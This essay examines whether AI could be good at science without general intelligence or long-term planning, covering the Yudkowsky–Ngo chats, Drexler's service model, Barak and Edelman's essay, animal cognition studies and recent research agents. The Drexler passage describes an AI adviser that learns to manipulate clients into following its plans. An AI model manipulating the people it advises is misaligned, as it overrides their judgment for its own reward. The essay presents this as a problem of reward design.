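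Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A developer might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but ordinary training would not make it good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones, because both take the same skills. He thought people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily engineers can build one without the other.

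Yudkowsky describes research and other difficult tasks as searches through possible actions for those whose results score well. A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and training may produce one reusable way of solving them all before it produces a separate trick for each. He pointed out that human brains evolved while people were making handaxes and outwitting one another, and that people later used the same brains to build nuclear power plants. He also cited GPT-3, an early large language model, which handled many subjects after one kind of training, whereas the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each.

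These examples show that broad ability can arise from a limited range of tasks, but not that it must, and the human example is a single case.

Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the brain areas that serve them, would be more likely to assume that any conscious being can both see and hear. So the impression that two abilities are closely related, or that they aren't, is poor evidence.

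Yudkowsky thought some kinds of intellectual work were easier to isolate than others. He thought a program might prove a difficult theorem by combining a huge stock of shallow patterns with a search like AlphaZero's. In comments on a summary that Ngo wrote later that month, he accepted that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it became powerful enough to destroy the world. (AI did help to prove it in November 2026.) He was much more worried about an AI that could design microscopic machines for protein-based factories to build.

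In the chats, he and Ngo discussed three reasons why science is harder to isolate than mathematics:

- A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result.
- A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world.
- A scientist has to devise experiments, which means planning.

An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider would avoid the last of these requirements, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a real difference. Ngo argued that the other requirements come in degrees too, since some physics is almost pure mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is the machinery needed to do something at all. In the sixteenth century, for example, making one mRNA vaccine would have been about as impossible as making millions.

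If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of Beth, a newcomer to a town who studies a map instead of memorising routes. Her knowledge would also help her avoid rush-hour traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town. But the site acknowledges that nobody has a mature theory of generality. Without one, it is hard to predict which abilities will transfer to other tasks, as Beth's would.

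On a stricter version of this view, general intelligence is all or nothing, like Turing completeness in computers. A machine with a few basic operations and enough memory can carry out any computation that any other computer can, but it may lose that ability if one of those operations is removed. By this argument, a mind either can form any new concept and plan with it or has only a collection of fixed tricks. A mind that could invent a new branch of mathematics would therefore already have what it needs to learn military strategy.

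Supporters of the threshold argue that without it, animals would vary far more in what they can think about, people would cope worse with unfamiliar subjects, and more of the world would remain beyond human understanding. But the comparison with computers is weaker than it looks, because ordinary computers passed their threshold, the ability to carry out any computation, decades ago without becoming generally intelligent. It is also unclear how much variety among animals would count as "far more".

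### Ngo's less ambitious scientist

Ngo argued that people are a poor guide to how closely scientific ability is tied to general planning and the pursuit of goals. Natural selection favored human ancestors for surviving and gaining influence, and hardly at all for doing science. An AI trained mostly on scientific problems might therefore become far better than people at science while remaining worse at seeking power.

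He also pointed out that genes can't pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world almost from the beginning. That favours brains that can learn anything. An AI can keep what earlier training taught it, so it is under less pressure to become such a learner. Yudkowsky accepted this difference.

Ngo imagined an AI that had practised scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be excellent at finding patterns in the results, but after a week or a month it would lose track of what it was doing, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would be reliable. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens but could handle passages of about 4,000.

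The two also drew different lessons from the gap between people, who have built cities and spacecraft, and chimpanzees, who haven't. In his summary, Ngo argued that the gap is unlikely to be the result of human ancestors acquiring a new and general way of thinking, because the two species' brains are very similar and their ancestors separated fairly recently. He preferred an explanation that combines larger brains, many small adaptations and a richer culture.

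On this account, chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence, but evolution never directed it towards technology. Being slightly better at inventing tools helps little if nobody copies the tools accurately and improves them. Once people could pass on knowledge reliably, this skill became much more useful. AI learns from human culture from the start, so Ngo didn't expect it to make a similar leap later.

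If Ngo is right, general ability can exist without being applied to everything. That would help engineers who want to direct a capable AI towards science. But the AI would still have the general ability, so this is a weaker kind of separation than Deep Blue's. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned the comparison in a comment, suggesting that predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than doing science has with surviving among chimpanzees.

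### Dividing research among many services

Engineers might also avoid building one general mind by dividing the work. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, including some that develop new services when people need them. Translation is his example of a service with a narrow task and broad knowledge. A translation system works better if it has some knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another. A scientific tool could similarly have broad knowledge of the world without having to act in it.

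For engineering, he describes a process like this:

1. One service discusses the request with a person and writes a rough description of what they want.
2. Another turns the description into exact specifications.
3. Other services propose designs, simulate them and score the results.
4. People compare the best designs, with help from further services, and decide what to build.

No service in this process is assigned to get its design built or to improve itself. Drexler argues that a single general agent would have to do the same work, but with the steps hidden inside it.

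He also explains how to reward an adviser without encouraging it to manipulate people. Suppose an AI can recommend either of two plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the client follows it | 10 | 8 |
| Chance that the client follows it | 50% | 90% |
| Expected benefit | 5 | 7.2 |

Suppose plan A would work better if the client followed it, but the client is more likely to follow plan B. An AI rewarded for actual outcomes will learn to recommend plan B, or to make its advice more persuasive. If training instead rewards it only for how good a plan would be if followed, plan A scores higher and persuasion doesn't affect the reward. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advisers that please their clients.

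This reward removes a reason to manipulate people, but not the ability to plan. An adviser that can compare the consequences of two plans has much of what it would need to carry them out. Yudkowsky similarly wrote, in response to Ngo's summary, that an AI that only writes plans becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its output to a motor.

Drexler intends the whole collection of services to be as capable as a general agent, so his proposal keeps general planning out of the individual parts but not the system as a whole. He accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build. Dividing the work is easiest when people already know the steps. Engineers know how to break down the design of a bridge, but someone trying to explain an unexpected result may not know what to do next.

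### Short tasks and long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman separate abilities by how far ahead one must look to use them. They count designing a bridge, writing a program and winning a chess game as short-term tasks, because others can judge the product on its own merits. Running a company for a decade is a long-term task, because nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. They accept that engineers may one day build AI with long-term goals, but question whether it would have much advantage over people who use powerful tools for short-term tasks.

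One argument is that greater intelligence helps little in predicting the distant future. Better computers have greatly improved weather forecasts for the next few days, but a forecast for a particular day next year is little better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are similarly unpredictable, a superhuman planner's advantage would shrink quickly as it planned further ahead.

Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on an army test of cognitive ability. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-term decisions depend less on the skills in which AI is strongest. But the figures only show who gets each job, not how much a more able person would achieve in it. Companies may also choose their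 leaders for persistence or social skill, which AI might acquire too.

Long-term planning is also hard to train. Suppose each step of a task carries a 10 percent risk of a mistake that makes the whole task fail, and the AI is rewarded only if it succeeds at the end. It would be rewarded in 35 percent of its attempts at a 10-step task, but in only about one in 38,000 attempts at a 100-step task, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. A chess program can play many practice games quickly and return to earlier positions, but nobody can practise running a company that way.

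Barak and Edelman also doubt that short-term training would produce long-term goals by accident. GPT-3's training rewarded each prediction of the next token in human text separately, so it didn't learn to make its whole output as predictable as possible. If it had, it might write "blah" over and over, since the next "blah" is easy to guess after ten of them.

The essay treats a scientific paper as a short-term product, and a reader objects to this in a comment. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. It wasn't clear that his approach would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Experts can judge each paper in such a programme separately, but somebody has to decide that the whole is worth years of effort.

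A person could choose which problems to work on and leave solving them to an AI tool built for short-term tasks. Together they would have what makes a great scientist, even though the tool alone would lack part of it. This would work as long as the person could choose good problems and keep up with the results.

### What animals show

Animals might help settle whether abilities occur together, since many species have had to solve different problems. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle. Researchers look for it in animals much as Spearman did in schoolchildren, by giving many members of one species several tests and checking whether the scores correlate.

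Animals that do well on one cognitive task often do well on others. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, mice showed this tendency across five learning tasks, and one factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variation. Most of the bird species tested gave similar results. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, reports that one factor usually accounts for 30 to 60 percent of the variation in animals.

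These percentages are similar to the human ones, but they can come from weaker correlations, because the share of variation that the first principal component captures depends partly on the number of tests. With five equally correlated tasks, it captures 40 percent when each pair correlates at only 0.25, and it would capture 20 percent even if the tasks were unrelated. The fifteen tests in the Hungarian IQ battery had an average correlation of 0.50.

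Many of the animal studies are also small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that similar studies typically test fewer than 20 animals. In three of those studies, 6 to 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25. With 20 animals, two unrelated tests will show a correlation stronger than 0.2, positive or negative, about 40 percent of the time.

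Song sparrows are an exception to the usual pattern. Their scores formed two factors, and some tasks correlated only weakly with the main one. Their abilities may therefore be more separate, but the birds' scores also varied a lot from year to year, which would weaken any correlation.

Even a strong general factor in animals could reflect only how quickly they learn to link one thing with another. Many animal tests require learning that a colour or a place goes with food, so animals that learn such links quickly would do well on all of these tests, whatever their other abilities. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports a suggestion that animals rely more on this kind of learning, while people are more likely to look for a rule. So a general factor in mice and one in people may have different causes. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure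 of canine cognition*, which found a common factor in dogs, calls that factor only a statistical construct until further tests show what it measures.

In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object more broadly to Burkart and colleagues. They argue that general intelligence is a statistical pattern and not a mental trait, so it can't show how the mind works or how it evolved.

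Specialist species seem to be evidence that capabilities can be built separately, though their abilities are not much like scientific research. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries thousands of seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later from memory. Beavers build dams but don't use the same skill to build bridges. These animals show that evolution can produce an impressive ability that an animal doesn't use for every purpose. But research involves explaining things and solving new problems, while a nutcracker doesn't have to explain anything and beavers have been solving the same problem for millions of years.

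Yudkowsky, by contrast, suggested that if evolution could produce engineering skills one at a time, some animal might have evolved something like iron smelting. Iron claws would be useful to many predators, but no species has evolved to find ore and smelt it. He also considered whether an AI could design microscopic machines in the way a beaver builds dams, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default".

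Ngo replied that evolution has trouble with some things that engineers find easy, such as wheels. People can also supply the parts that a narrow system lacks. Yudkowsky also said it was no coincidence that no animal consists entirely of a visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, but this remark supports Ngo's reply better than Yudkowsky's own view. Such an animal would starve, but engineers have built many image classifiers that only recognise objects, and these can work this way because people power them and use the results.

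The argument that animal minds would be more varied if general intelligence had no threshold has the same weakness. Animals share ancestors, and nearly all of them have to find food, avoid danger and reproduce. That limits how different their minds can be, whether or not there is a threshold. No species has evolved to live by doing science, so we can't tell from animals whether a mind could do science and little else.

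### What research agents add

The AI systems that now contribute most broadly to research, such as GPT-6 Astra, are general, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's view. Ngo had expected AI to become superhuman at many kinds of research while remaining far less general than people, as it had in chess, Go and protein folding. Narrow systems did succeed at predicting protein structure and weather, but general models are ahead in research that involves reading, choosing an approach and writing up the result.

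Earlier models provide some evidence for separation. In early 2026, leading models outscored experts on science exams but failed almost completely at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Poor spatial reasoning may explain part of that failure, but a model could evidently know a great deal of science and still be bad at working out how a small, new environment works.

Knowing science and doing it are different skills, and they later improved together. Astra solved most of the games and contributed to new mathematics. As with benchmark scores, one ability may explain both results, or OpenAI may have trained the model for each.

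Current models also resemble Ngo's imaginary scientist in some ways. They don't permanently store new memories, and they still fail more often as tasks get longer. But the length of task they can complete has grown quickly, and Anthropic's Mythos could complete 16-hour tasks about half the time. It therefore seems that scientific skill can exist without long-term planning when a model's attention span is limited, but that this separation won't last unless developers choose to preserve it.

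Sixteen hours is still short compared with the plans Barak and Edelman have in mind, which take years. Their prediction that short-term tools would provide most of AI's power fits today's research agents fairly well, since people still choose many of the problems and judge the results. It would fit less well if agents began to direct whole research programmes better than people using the same tools.

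Yudkowsky's remark about connecting a planner to a motor has held up well. When researchers connected general language models to simulated robots, the models could carry out some of the tasks they described, though often clumsily. A planner may need only a new connection to act, so a developer who wants a tool that cannot act has to control what other people connect to it.

### Convenient or unavoidable?

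Developers have good reasons to build general research agents even if narrow ones are possible. A general model has a wider market, and text about every subject is already available, while a collection that taught only science would take work to assemble. A general agent can also move between reading papers, writing code and planning experiments, which saves people from having to divide the work as Drexler suggests.

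None of these reasons shows that science requires a general agent, and Hofstadter was wrong to think that chess required a general mind. To show that a narrow scientist can't be built at a practical cost, researchers would need to see serious attempts fail despite having computing power and data comparable to what general models receive. Companies have had little reason to pay for such attempts.

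When Yudkowsky returned to the red and blue cars, he agreed that engineers could in principle build a driver that was completely unable to drive a blue one. He said his concern was what present methods would produce first. His position therefore allows that scientific ability could exist separately, but he doubts that developers will find a way to build it separately before they build something more general. Ngo and Drexler were more optimistic about that, though Drexler also expected people to build general agents eventually unless somebody prevented it.

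Researchers could test part of the disagreement by training two identical copies of a modest language model, one to design short laboratory experiments and the other, with the same amount of training, to recall scientific facts. Both would then try planning tasks unrelated to science, such as running a simulated shop for a year. If the first copy became much better at running the shop, learning to design experiments would seem to build a general planning skill. If it improved only at science, engineers would have more reason to think they could build skill at designing experiments on its own.

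The result would depend on the original model's training data, since almost any collection of human text contains many plans. Researchers would have to repeat the test with models trained on much less text about business, politics and persuasion. They would also need to vary the length of the experiments, because a skill that applies only to science over an afternoon's work might apply more widely over a year-long project that depends on other people.
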